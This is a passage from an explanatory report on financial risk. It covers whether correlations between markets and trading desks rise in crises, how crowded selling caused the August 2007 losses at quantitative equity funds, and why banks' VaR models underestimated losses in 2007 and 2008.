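They applied the correction to three crises, each time comparing the turbulent weeks with a longer period that included them.

| Crisis | Other markets tested | Significant rises, raw correlations | Significant rises, corrected correlations |
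|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, October 1997 | 27 | 15 | 1 (Italy) |
| Mexico, December 1994 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| United States, October 1987 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The correction lowers Hong Kong's correlation with Germany in the crisis month from 0.90 to 0.64, and its correlation with the Netherlands from 0.74 to 0.40. The result held up with different dates, currencies and return frequencies. The corrected figures never showed more than four cases of contagion for the 1997 crisis.

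But "no significant rise" is a weaker finding than "no rise". Hong Kong's average corrected correlation with the other markets rose from 0.22 in the stable period to 0.32 in the crisis month. Its correlation with France rose from 0.25 to 0.60, but this didn't count as contagion because a correlation estimated from one month of data is imprecise. The 0.60 had a standard error of 0.18.

The published test is also stricter than usual because it divides the rise in correlation by the sum of the two standard errors. The common formula for independent estimates divides by the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, which is smaller. Applying that formula to the same published figures would make the rises for Spain in 1997 and Britain in 1987 significant too.

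A more basic criticism is that the correction assumes the shock runs one way, from Hong Kong to the other market, with no feedback and no outside event affecting both. Forbes and Rigobon acknowledge that their results depend on this, though they cite early work suggesting that violations matter little. The correction also assumes that the part of the other market's variance that is independent of Hong Kong stays constant.

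Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia (2005), in *'Some Contagion, some Interdependence'*, argue that the "no contagion" result comes from arbitrary and unrealistic restrictions on the variance of country-specific shocks. News that moves only Hong Kong's market raises the variance there and, if nothing else changes, lowers its correlations with other markets. A correction that treats all the extra variance as if it could spread abroad therefore removes too much. Corsetti and colleagues found contagion from Hong Kong in at least five of the 17 countries in their sample, whereas existing tests found it in only one.

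Rigobon's later review is more cautious than the title of the 1999 paper. He still holds that correlations can rise in a crisis even when the transmission of shocks hasn't changed, but he concludes that no single technique can solve the whole problem. He adds that some crises, such as Brazil's in 1999 and Turkey's in 2000, hardly spread at all, so a theory in which every crisis is contagious must be wrong too.

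### Comparing falls with rises

Researchers can avoid part of this dispute by comparing the correlation between markets during large falls with the correlation during equally large rises. Under a normal distribution, which is symmetric, the two would be equal. If markets are more correlated when they fall, volatility alone cannot explain the difference.

Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, made this comparison with monthly returns from January 1959 to December 1996. They paired the American stock market with those of Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and looked at months when both markets in a pair moved beyond a threshold in the same direction. For a normal distribution, the correlation in such months falls towards zero as the threshold rises. The previous table shows the opposite effect because it mixes large gains and large losses in one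 sample.

Their results for the United States and Britain, whose correlation over all months was 0.52, are as follows.

| Distance of threshold from the average return | Joint falls | Joint rises | Expected under a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 3 points | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 5 points | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 8 points | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 points | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

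The correlation for joint rises stays fairly close to the normal benchmark, but the correlation for joint falls moves away from it and at ten points is more than three times the expected figure. At thresholds chosen to balance bias against precision, the correlation across the four pairs averaged 0.505 for joint falls and 0.124 for joint rises. The difference was statistically significant for every pair except the one with Japan.

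These correlations are parameters of a model fitted to the tails, and in that model the two averages correspond to coefficients of tail dependence of about 0.37 and 0.09. The samples are small, with 16 to 25 bad months out of 456 for each country at the chosen thresholds, and the standard error for the American and British joint falls was 0.12. The 1987 crash alone did not produce the result, since the British market had 19 months in the lowest category.

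A similar asymmetry exists within a single country. In *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, Ang and Chen sorted American shares into portfolios by industry, company size and other traits, and compared each portfolio with the American market from July 1963 to December 1998. When a portfolio and the market fell together, their correlation averaged about 87.6%, while a normal distribution would imply about 76%. When both rose, Ang and Chen could not distinguish the data from what a normal distribution would imply. Leaving out October 1987 did not change the finding.

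Both percentages are high partly because each portfolio belongs to the market it is compared with. The gap of 11.6 percentage points is more useful to a bank. It was larger for small companies, shares that had recently done badly, and shares with a low beta, meaning those that normally react little to the market. It was also significant in traditionally defensive industries such as utilities. Shares that a desk holds for safety may therefore diversify its book least when the market falls.

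Ang and Chen's measure describes how closely the sizes of the falls match on days when both sides fall. It doesn't count how often such days occur, and simultaneous breaches of desk limits depend on that frequency. *Dependence Structure and Extreme Comovements in International Equity and Bond Markets* also notes that this kind of correlation is limited in how well it describes extreme events, and proposes a model that switches between a normal state and one with asymmetric dependence. Ang and Chen found that models with switching states came closest to the data, although none reproduced the whole asymmetry.

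### When the hedge stops working

Banks also rely on negative correlations. A bond desk may gain when a share desk loses, so the bank can allow both desks larger limits. The statistical effect should help here, because the formula makes a correlation stronger in whichever direction it already runs. A correlation of −0.3 between shares and a hedge should become −0.58 when the variance of shares rises fivefold.

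Some hedges have become less strongly correlated with shares in a crisis. Advisor Perspectives (2025) compared correlations around spikes in the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for American shares, with those three months earlier. Gold became less negatively correlated with shares, and short-term debt showed a similar change. Higher volatility in shares cannot explain a move towards zero, so either the link has weakened or the hedge has become more volatile for reasons unrelated to shares. In both cases, the hedge offsets a smaller part of the loss for each dollar at risk.

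Government bonds have behaved inconsistently in the shocks since 2020. In mid-March 2020, investors who needed cash sold US Treasury bonds as well as shares, and the prices of both fell for more than a week. In early August 2024, when Japanese shares had their worst day since 1987, Treasuries rose as shares fell. In April 2025, after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, Treasuries rose as shares fell, but a few days later both were falling. These episodes are too short to give a precise correlation between bonds and shares, but they show that its sign can change within a week.

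A hedge's correlation can rise enough to do damage while staying far below one. Suppose a share desk and a bond desk each have a VaR of $10m and the bank assumes a correlation of −0.3. The square-root formula gives a joint VaR of $11.8m. At a correlation of 0.3, which most people would still call low, it is $16.1m, or 36% more.

### Why the cause doesn't rescue the limit

The dispute over contagion matters much less to a bank whose desk limits add up to more than its firm-wide limit than to a government deciding whether to help a country caught up in another country's crisis. The bank has to survive the volatile days, and its desks' losses are more closely correlated on those days whether or not the underlying relation has changed.

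The ten desks in the earlier example have limits of $10m each, a correlation of 0.2 between any two, and a firm-wide limit of $53m. If the correlation comes entirely from one market factor, that factor accounts for a fifth of each desk's variance. Now imagine a crisis in which the factor's variance rises fivefold, but each desk reacts to it as before and the rest of each desk's risk stays the same. There is no contagion by Forbes and Rigobon's definition.

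The shared part of each desk's variance grows from 0.2 to 1.0, while the separate part stays at 0.8. The correlation between any two desks is therefore 1.0/1.8, or 0.56. This is higher than the 0.42 in the first table because the turbulence now reaches both desks through the factor. If nobody trades, each desk's VaR rises to $13.4m and the firm's to $104m. The desks are over their limits, so each cuts its positions by about a quarter to get back to $10m. The firm's VaR is then $77.5m, which is still 46% over its limit even though every desk is within its own.

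A bank can miss a rise in correlations if it updates its volatilities but leaves the correlations at their long-run average. In *Value-at-risk and market crashes*, Brooks and Persand examine the assumption, built into methods such as RiskMetrics, that volatilities and correlations are constant and unrelated to each other. They show that VaR can be too low if correlations rise with volatility.

The choice of data can make the error worse. Many banks estimate correlations from recent months, or give recent days more weight, because markets change and older data may mislead. Loretan and English warn that if those months were calm, the bank will underestimate both volatility and correlation, and so overstate its diversification. After a turbulent period, the same method will make the bank too cautious. They advise against leaving out either kind of period. For a severe scenario, they suggest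 estimating correlations from past periods of high volatility, so that the bank doesn't test large price moves with correlations from calm periods.

How well a bank can prepare depends partly on why correlations rise. If the relation between markets is stable, the bank can calculate a crisis correlation in advance from ordinary data and an assumed rise in variance, as in the ten-desk example. It cannot do this if the relation itself changes. The evidence on joint falls in share prices suggests that the calculated figure would often be too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum. The calculation also depends on a rise in market volatility, so it would have given little warning of August 2007, when quantitative share-trading strategies lost money together while the main stock indices moved comparatively little.

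## Why did quantitative equity portfolios lose together in August 2007?

On 7 and 8 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds suffered record losses while the American stock market rose. These quantitative funds used computer models to choose which shares to buy and which to sell short, and had designed their portfolios so that movements in the overall market would hardly affect them. The most likely explanation for the losses is crowding, in which many of the funds held similar positions, so sales by one caused losses for the others, which then sold too.

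### Portfolios built to ignore the market

A market-neutral equity portfolio holds equal amounts of shares long and short, so its gains and losses roughly cancel when the whole market moves. It makes money when the shares it has bought do better than those it has sold short. Because it has hundreds of positions on each side, bad news about any one company has little effect on the portfolio.

The trouble that summer began in the credit markets. Two Bear Stearns credit funds collapsed in June, and Sowood, another hedge fund, lost more than half its value in July. Managers of quantitative equity portfolios had good reason to expect little connection with those markets, because their market-neutral funds mostly held listed shares, which trade all day at public prices, and had little or no exposure to mortgages.

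Hedge funds and bank trading desks keep their positions secret, so outsiders can only study the episode indirectly. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple market-neutral strategy on more than 3,600 American shares. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The position in share i is

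wᵢ = −(rᵢ − r̄) / N

where rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day, r̄ is the average return of all the shares, and N is the number of shares. A share that lagged the average by 2% gets twice as large a long position as one that lagged by 1%. The positions add up to zero, so the long and short sides are equal.

The strategy profits when yesterday's price movements reverse. They often do, because a large seller can push a price below its usual level for a few hours, and whoever buys then makes a small profit when it recovers. The strategy loses when prices keep moving in the same direction, which happens when someone has so much to sell that it takes days. The simulation is therefore useful for detecting large liquidations.

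Before trading costs, the strategy would have earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006. Khandani and Lo attribute much of the decline to competition, as more money pursued the same small profits. Funds could keep up their returns by borrowing. Leverage here means the sum of long and short positions divided by the fund's own capital, so $100m long and $100m short on $25m of capital is 8:1. In 2006 a fund needed leverage of almost 8:1 to earn what the strategy had earned at 2:1 in 1998. Khandani and Lo therefore used 8:1 for their more realistic simulation. They had no records of what funds borrowed, but in a later paper they describe ratios between 4:1 and 10:1 as quite common.

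### Three days of losses and a rebound

| Day in August 2007 | S&P 500 share index | Simulated strategy at 2:1 | Simulated strategy at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Sum of the five days | +1.57% | −0.43% | −1.72% |

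The strategy made money on Monday. On Tuesday it lost a little over two daily standard deviations, which was bad but not extraordinary. On Wednesday it lost more than five, even though the S&P 500 gained 1.44%. It lost almost exactly as much on Thursday, when the wider market also fell. The three-day loss was 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations of the three-day return if daily returns are independent. A fund with 8:1 leverage would have lost more than a quarter of its capital. The strategy recovered most of the loss on Friday.

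Real funds had a similar week. Khandani and Lo collected press reports of month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the industry's most reliable firms. A key fund at Renaissance Technologies was down 8.7%, Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities fund was down 18% by 8 August, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such day would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe. Khandani and Lo conclude that either returns had much fatter tails than the models assumed or their standard deviation had jumped.

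A fund's loss for the week depended on what it did before Friday. At 8:1 leverage, a fund that kept its positions the same size all week would have lost 1.72%. A fund that reset its leverage to 8:1 each day, and so held smaller positions after each loss, would have lost 5.52%. If that second fund had halved its leverage on Thursday night, it would have lost about 15% over the week, and if it had sold everything that night, about 24%.

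A fund that loses capital must also close positions to keep its leverage constant. Suppose a fund began Tuesday with $100m of capital and $800m of long and short positions, for leverage of 8:1. If it lost $27m in three days, it would have $73m of capital. With positions still at $800m, its leverage would be about 11:1, and it would have to close about $220m of positions to return to 8:1.

### The unwind hypothesis

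Khandani and Lo propose that the losses began when somebody rapidly closed one or more large market-neutral portfolios. Closing such a portfolio means selling the shares it holds long, which lowers their prices, and buying back the shares it has sold short, which raises theirs. Any other fund with the same positions therefore loses on both sides. The stock index can stay flat or even rise, because the buying and selling are equal in size.

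Khandani and Lo suspect that the first seller was a hedge fund with several strategies or a bank's proprietary-trading desk, which trades with the bank's own money. Such a firm might have lost money on mortgages and needed to raise cash or reduce its risk, and it could sell shares more easily than mortgage securities at that point. The timing fits, because firms take several working days after the end of a month to value their portfolios, and many would have seen their July credit losses in the second week of August.

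The pattern of returns by company size also points to a large quantitative portfolio. Khandani and Lo ran the strategy separately on ten groups of shares, ordered by company size. Over the three bad days it lost 9.33% in the fourth-smallest group and 8.95% in the fifth, but only 3.46% among the largest companies, and it gained 2.54% among the smallest. Large funds had most reason to trade in the middle groups, because the largest companies offered this kind of strategy little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade in volume.

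Friday's rebound is the best evidence that the models had not stopped working. If investors had permanently changed their view of what these shares were worth, prices would have stayed at their new levels. A price that recovers as soon as the selling stops suggests that the seller needed cash rather than that it knew something bad about the companies.

In this explanation, the quality of the models matters little. Khandani and Lo illustrate this by imagining funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. The rule has no value for predicting returns, but if it became popular and one large fund closed its positions quickly, every other fund using it would lose money, as would anyone whose portfolio overlapped with theirs.

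### Dating the sales

A year later, in a second paper with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) tested the hypothesis on records of individual trades. They built five long/short portfolios from the 1,500 shares in a broad S&P index, each using a well-known way of choosing shares. Three were based on how cheap a share was relative to the company's book value, earnings or cash flow. The other two were based on momentum, meaning a recent rise in a share's price or earnings. Each portfolio held the top tenth of shares on its measure and shorted the bottom tenth.

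If funds were closing portfolios of this kind, shares that ranked near the top or bottom on these measures should have traded unusually heavily. Khandani and Lo tested this by calculating how much of each day's variation in trading volume between shares the five rankings explained. The proportion stayed below 5% until July 2007 and rose above 10% in early August. The rankings also explained 13.9% of the differences in returns on 8 August, more than on any other day that year.

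The three cheap-share portfolios had been losing value since early July, and by 26 July a trade of a given size moved prices about 50% more than it had on 2 July. The dislocation seems to have built up for weeks before the three days in August. At 8:1 leverage, the portfolio based on book value would have lost 24% between the morning of 1 August and the close on 7 August, before the worst losses. The momentum portfolios held up until 8 August, when they fell sharply too. A leveraged portfolio based on price momentum would have lost about 31% on 8 and 9 August.

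Using a version of their original strategy that traded every five minutes, Khandani and Lo identified two waves of selling. The first lasted from about 10:45am to about 11:30am on 1 August. Portfolios based on book value and earnings suddenly lost money and the other three gained a little, so whoever was selling had probably been long the first two and short the others. The second wave lasted from the market open on 6 August until about 1pm. It was strongest in shares of financial companies ranked at the extremes on book value and earnings momentum.

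The finer data puts the start of the main episode a day earlier, on 6 August, when the daily simulation had shown a profit. But the two waves are only a plausible reconstruction, because Khandani and Lo inferred their start and end times partly from the shape of the charts.

The second paper also attributes the losses to a shortage of buyers. By 2007 many hedge funds and trading desks were acting as unofficial market makers. They bought shares that others were selling in a hurry and held them for minutes or hours. Unlike the official market makers on the exchanges, they could stop at any time. The five-minute strategy simulates this kind of trading, and on 8 August it lost an average of 0.19% on each five-minute holding. Khandani and Lo infer that some of these traders withdrew that morning after seeing losses on the previous two days, which left the remaining sellers to push prices further.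 Anyone who followed the daily strategy's signals from 8 August and held for five days would have earned 8.2% without extra leverage.

Khandani and Lo's interpretation of the losses as a withdrawal is less certain than the rest of the account. Heavy selling alone could produce such losses, and one of their two supporting measures, the effect of a trade on prices, jumped suddenly on 10 August, after the worst losses.

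Both papers infer what traders held from the returns of strategies that perhaps nobody followed exactly. This method cannot identify the first seller or establish whether a lender forced the sale. As Khandani and Lo acknowledge, several managers might have independently decided to reduce their risk at the start of August, without realising how many others held the same shares. The link to mortgages also remains an informed guess. In their first paper, Khandani and Lo said that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. They withdrew this claim in the second, because even those directly involved may have seen only their own part of it.

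### Correlations of over 80%

The two papers rely on simulations, but Kane and Enos (2008), in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*, published returns from a quantitative portfolio they ran. Over 676 trading days up to 7 August 2007, its daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.228%, with nothing to suggest that an extreme loss was likely. It then lost about 4% on 8 August and another 4% on 9 August, each a loss of more than 17 standard deviations. Shares in every country and industry it traded were affected.

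They compared their portfolio with a hypothetical strategy that bet on share prices reversing after three days. Quantitative managers had long relied on slower and faster strategies having almost unrelated returns, so that one might make money when the other did badly. The correlation between the portfolio and the hypothetical strategy was 18% from January to July 2007, but 84% from 1 to 15 August. Both lost money on 8 and 9 August and recovered on the next two trading days.

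The second figure, 84%, comes from only eleven trading days, and four of them dominate it. It is also open to Loretan and English's general objection to crisis correlations, that higher variance can raise a measured correlation even when the underlying relation hasn't changed. Judging from the standard deviations that Kane and Enos report, their portfolio's variance in the first half of August was 75 to 80 times its earlier level. A rise of that size would by itself lift the measured correlation from 0.18 to about 0.85. The jump to 84% therefore doesn't prove that a new relation had appeared between the strategies.

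The evidence for crowding comes more from what caused the volatility. On 8 August the stock market rose, and no economic news explained why the share prices of hundreds of apparently unrelated companies moved in the directions that hurt quantitative funds most. Kane and Enos argue that only widespread selling could have done this. No two funds had identical portfolios, but each fund's portfolio overlapped with the others' combined holdings. If every fund made a modest and prudent cut of 10%, their combined sales could be ruinous for all.

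A bank could have measured the correlation between the two strategies perfectly until July and still been badly wrong about August. The 18% correlation described how the strategies behaved when their owners were not forced to sell. It did not show who else owned the same shares or how much those owners had borrowed.

### How a limit adds to the selling

Selling by one firm spreads to others. The first firm loses money, perhaps in another market, or its lender makes a margin call (a demand for more collateral). It has to raise cash or reduce risk, so it sells whatever it can sell quickly. Its sales push prices down, and firms with similar positions lose money too. Their capital shrinks and their measured risk rises, which pushes them towards the limits that they or their lenders have set. They sell as well, prices fall again, and the process repeats until the selling is complete or buyers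 with spare cash arrive.

Lenders can make this worse. Khandani and Lo's second paper summarises an argument by the economist Markus Brunnermeier, who estimated in 2008 that total expected losses on American mortgages were no larger than the wealth lost when the stock market falls by 2% or 3%. A loss that size would not normally cause a crisis. He attributes the damage to a spiral in which falling prices weaken borrowers and rising volatility leads lenders to demand more collateral for the same position, so borrowers have to sell even more.

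A bank's firm-wide limit can start the chain. Suppose a mortgage desk and a share desk each have a VaR of $10m, their results are uncorrelated, and the firm-wide limit is $14.1m, the combined VaR from the square-root formula. Turbulence in the mortgage market then raises the mortgage desk's VaR to $13m, and the desk can't find buyers for its holdings. To stay within the firm-wide limit, the bank has to cut the share desk's VaR to $5.6m, which means closing 44% of its positions. The share desk has to sell because the same limit covers both desks, even though nothing has happened in the share market and the correlation between the assets is still zero.

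A VaR limit can then make a desk sell in turn. Suppose a desk trades Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy and is using all of its $10m VaR limit on Tuesday morning. At the strategy's normal volatility, the limit allows it to hold $827m of shares long and the same amount short. Each evening the desk updates its variance estimate by a common rule, giving a weight of 6% to the day's squared return and 94% to the previous estimate. It then cuts its positions until its VaR is $10m again.

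| Day | Long positions allowed by the limit | Result if the desk keeps to the limit | Result if it holds its original positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | $827m | −$9.6m | −$9.6m |
| Wednesday 8 August | $743m | −$21.0m | −$23.4m |
| Thursday 9 August | $482m | −$13.8m | −$23.6m |
| Friday 10 August | $386m | +$22.9m | +$48.9m |
| Total | | −$21.5m | −$7.7m |

By Thursday evening the limit has saved the desk about $12m. But the desk has had to sell more than half of its long positions and buy back the same proportion of its shorts, so its remaining positions are too small to benefit much from the rebound. Nobody on the desk could know that the selling was almost over, and if it had continued for another week, cutting early would have looked wise.

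The table also assumes that the desk's own trades don't move prices, which is reasonable for one desk. But if twenty desks hold the same shares and follow the same rule, they will all try to close $261m of long positions and the same amount of short positions after Wednesday's loss. Their trades then help cause Thursday's loss, which raises every desk's VaR again. Khandani and Lo make this point about VaR in general. Standard risk models treat volatility as external to the portfolio, but when a strategy is popular enough, the decision to sell it changes the risk the model was supposed to measure.

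Cutting positions earlier, while markets are calm, would reduce the danger for everyone, but a fund that keeps its leverage while others reduce theirs will earn more and also face less risk of a general collapse. Khandani and Lo compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement that would benefit both. Kane and Enos expect the next rush to sell to be faster, because managers learned in August 2007 the advantage of being first to leave.

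The funds of August 2007 could arrive at similar portfolios without watching or imitating each other, which differs from the herding that Burghof and Dresel modelled among traders in one room. The funds used the same historical data, which pointed to the same profitable patterns, and many bought their risk models from the same few suppliers.

### Why 1998 looked different

In August 1998 a similar chain of forced sales began in the bond market. Russia defaulted on its government bonds on 17 August, and investors around the world moved money into safer assets, causing heavy losses at Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that made highly leveraged bets on small differences between bond prices. Margin calls forced LTCM and its imitators to sell, which widened the price differences further and led to more margin calls. In September a consortium agreed to bail out the fund.

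Khandani and Lo ran their share strategy over August and September 1998 and found that the crisis had little effect on it. It gained 0.96% on the day of the Russian default, 1.04% on 21 August, when LTCM lost $550m, and 1.21% on 24 September, when news of the bailout emerged. The strategy had no run of large losses and was profitable on most days in both months. However, it lost 1.62% on 31 August and gained 6.59% the next day, much like the end of the 2007 episode, so their statement that it showed "not a single sign of stress" that August is slightly too strong.

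Khandani and Lo offer three explanations for why these portfolios did not suffer similar losses in August 1998, and think all three may be partly right. Fewer firms ran both bond and share strategies in 1998, so a loss in one was less likely to force sales in the other. Less money was invested in market-neutral share strategies, so a fund could sell without moving prices as far. The strategies also still earned enough that funds needed less leverage. By the start of 2007, the long/short and market-neutral share funds in one large database managed more than $160bn. The average such fund had $229m by July 2007, up from $62m in January 1994.

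Hedge-fund returns had also begun to reflect these connections. The correlation between an index of multi-strategy funds and one of long/short share funds was 0.69 higher in absolute value from 2001 to mid-2007 than from 1994 to 2000. Khandani and Lo point out that part of the increase came from the decline in share-price volatility. Even so, a bank that treated its bond and share desks as separate, based on the experience of 1998, would have been relying on a relation that was already out of date.

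### Did banks hold the same positions?

After the turmoil of 1998, *The Economist* and others had already argued that a rise in volatility pushed banks over their VaR limits and forced them to sell into falling markets. Jorion (2007), in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, calls this the "vicious circle" hypothesis. He points out that it requires most banks to start with similar positions. If one bank has to sell what another has to buy, they can trade with each other without moving prices much.

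He used the quarterly reports of eleven large American banks to test whether they held similar positions. If they did, their trading revenues should have risen and fallen together. From 1995 to 2003 the average correlation between any two banks' trading revenues, measured relative to their trading assets, was only 0.163. It was even lower within each business: 0.149 for shares, 0.073 for currencies, 0.069 for interest rates and other fixed-income trading, and −0.039 for commodities. Regulators used VaR to set the capital that banks had to hold against market risk, and quarterly changes in that capital had an average correlation of −0.033 between banks.

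Jorion also found that the four businesses diversified each other within each bank. On average, their separate risks added up to 174% of the bank's actual trading risk. He concluded that the data did not support the fear that banks' use of VaR was making markets more volatile by leading banks to hold similar positions.

The averages weight every bank equally, but the two largest trading operations, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, together held 69% of the eleven banks' trading assets. The correlation between these two was 0.709, which matters more for the health of the market than a weak correlation between smaller banks such as Keycorp and Mellon. The eleven banks' combined trading revenue was negative in only one quarter, the third quarter of 1998, when the larger banks lost money in the LTCM crisis.

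Jorion acknowledged that quarterly figures could hide the risk of fast-moving portfolios and that he had too few observations to examine correlations in the tails. August 2007 shows how much risk quarterly figures can hide. The simulated strategy lost 6.85% in three days but only 0.43% over the week, and an index of market-neutral hedge funds fell just 0.39% in August. A crowded trade could therefore nearly ruin a leveraged desk yet barely show in its quarterly report, if the desk held its positions until the rebound. Jorion also cites earlier work by Berkowitz and O'Brien, who used daily data for six American banks from 1998 to early 2000 and found an average correlation of 0.17, which doubled when they measured returns over five days.

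His results rule out one version of the theory, in which American banks generally held much the same positions from one quarter to the next, but a few desks at different banks could still have shared a position that mattered only when everyone tried to exit it. The sample also leaves out the large American investment banks of the time, including Goldman Sachs, and the hedge funds that held many of the same shares as the banks' quantitative desks. Selling by those hedge funds could cause a bank losses even if no other bank held the same positions.

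The evidence connecting August 2007 to banks' own trading limits is mostly circumstantial. Khandani and Lo name a proprietary desk as a possible first seller, but they had no data from one. Goldman's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30%, but it belonged to the bank's asset-management business, which invests mainly for clients, so its loss doesn't measure what a desk with a VaR limit lost. A desk that held the same shares would still have been hit by the price falls, whoever sold first. To guard against this, a bank needs to know how crowded its positions are and how quickly it could sell them in a falling market, neither of which is in its record of desk profits and losses.

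## How much of the banks' losses in 2007 and 2008 came from misjudged diversification?

Banks check their VaR models by counting exceptions, which are days when the trading loss exceeds that day's reported VaR. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a correct model should produce about 0.6 exceptions a quarter at the 99% level and 3.2 at the 95% level. In the third quarter of 2007, which included the August losses on quantitative share portfolios, the Swiss bank UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99% level, its first since 1998.

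*Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) gives the counts for five of the six banks below. The counts for Lehman Brothers come from *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a news report from late 2007.

| Bank | VaR level | Expected per quarter | First half of 2007 | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 0.6 | 0 | 16 | 13 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 0.6 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
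| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 3.2 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 3.2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3.2 | 0 | 3 | – |

Some of these counts are much worse than others. If days are independent, a correct model would produce five or more exceptions at the 95% level in about one in five quarters, so Goldman's third quarter was unremarkable. Its ten exceptions for the year were fewer than the 13 expected. Bear Stearns's ten in one quarter would occur about once in 900 quarters, and Credit Suisse's seven at the 99% level about once in 300,000.

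A normal number of VaR exceptions doesn't show that a bank is safe. Lehman had three, almost exactly what a correct model would produce, and went bankrupt a year later. The count also doesn't show how far losses exceed VaR. Merrill Lynch admitted in the same quarter that its VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses".

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) uses confidential daily figures, running through 2008, for five large American banks. From June 2007 through the main events of the crisis, three of the banks lost more than their 99% VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10% of days. In a year of 250 trading days, that is 7 to 10 such days at the first three banks and about 12 and 25 at the other two, compared with an expected 2.5.

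### Why exceptions don't identify the cause

VaR will be too low if the desks' losses have become more closely correlated, if each desk's losses have become larger, or if the model assigns almost no risk to some positions. Credit Suisse announced after the third quarter that it would revise its models to include higher correlations between assets, so it evidently blamed correlation for at least part of its shortfall. It had no exceptions in the fourth quarter, which is consistent with its diagnosis but doesn't confirm it, since a bank also has fewer exceptions when its volatility estimates catch up with the market or it cuts its positions.

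To compare the effects of correlation and volatility, suppose a bank has four equally large trading businesses with normally distributed results and a correlation of 0.11 between any two. Their separate VaRs add up to 173% of the bank's VaR, close to the average of 174% in Jorion's earlier study of eleven American banks. The market then changes, but the bank keeps reporting its old VaR. The table uses a crisis correlation of 0.37, the average correlation that bond spreads reached in 1998.

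| Change in the market | Correct VaR as a multiple of reported VaR | Exceptions in 250 days at the 99% level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| Correlations rise to 0.37 | 1.26 | 8 |
| Correlations rise to 1 | 1.73 | 22 |
| Volatility doubles | 2.00 | 31 |
| Volatility doubles and correlations rise to 0.37 | 2.52 | 44 |

Doubling volatility adds nearly four times as much to the correct VaR as the rise in correlation to 0.37 does. It also adds more than a rise in every correlation to 1 would.

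The three better American banks had 7 to 10 exceptions a year. Either a rise in correlation to about 0.37 or a rise in volatility of 21% to 33% could explain these on its own.

Volatility and correlation usually rise together in a crisis, as in the earlier ten-desk example, so there is no unique way to determine how much each contributed. In the table, the higher correlation adds 26% of the original VaR if volatility is normal and 52% if volatility has doubled. An analyst who counts volatility first will therefore attribute twice as much to correlation as one who counts correlation first.

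### Volatility estimates from quiet years

Banks entered the crisis with data from an unusually calm period. Jorion estimates that the daily volatility of the S&P 500 averaged only 0.7% from 2004 to 2006. Many VaR models use a volatility estimate averaged over the previous year, and he shows that such an estimate lagged behind a more responsive one from mid-2007, just as the banks' exceptions began.

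Volatility estimates can lag well behind actual volatility. Suppose volatility doubles from 0.7% to 1.4% and stays there. A quarter later, a bank that averages squared returns over the past year will estimate volatility at 0.93%, and one that averages them over three years will estimate it at 0.78%. The rule that the hypothetical share desk used in August 2007, which gives the latest day a weight of 6%, will produce an estimate of 1.39%.

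The five banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study used one to five years of market data, and about three on average. They added new data about a month late on average. Three of the banks used standard historical simulation, which applies each past day's price movements to the bank's present positions and ranks the hypothetical results. With 1,000 past days, the 99% VaR is roughly the tenth-worst result.

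Historical simulation needs no separate estimate of correlation. Two desks lose together in the simulation as often as their present positions would have lost together on the sampled days. A bank using this method therefore can't correct its correlations by changing one number. If the sample is too calm, the bank has to change the days or their weights.

To see how much the slow updating mattered, O'Brien and Szerszen built an alternative VaR from nothing but each bank's own daily trading results over the previous two years. They used a GARCH model, which forecasts the next day's variance from the latest forecast and the latest surprise:

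σₜ² = b₀ + b₁σₜ₋₁² + b₂εₜ₋₁²

Here σₜ² is the variance forecast for day t, and εₜ₋₁ is the difference between the previous day's result and its expected value. The constants b₀, b₁ and b₂ control how strongly the forecast reacts to a surprise and how long the reaction lasts.

Before June 2007, the banks' losses exceeded this simple VaR on 0.9% of days on average, close to the intended 1%. During the crisis they exceeded it too often, but less often than they exceeded the banks' own VaRs, and the exceptions no longer clustered. The improvement was greatest at the two banks with exception rates of 5% and 10%, where the simple VaR performed about as well as at the other three. Those two banks had raised their own VaRs extremely slowly, despite several very large losses.

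Much of the excess exceptions at the two worst banks therefore came from VaRs that didn't keep up with the banks' results. Correlation may also have contributed, because a bank's overall results become more volatile both when each desk's results do and when the desks start to lose money on the same days. The GARCH model responds to both changes but doesn't separate their effects. It also overreacted to large one-day losses, and a bank could not use it to set desk limits because it doesn't show which positions the risk comes from.

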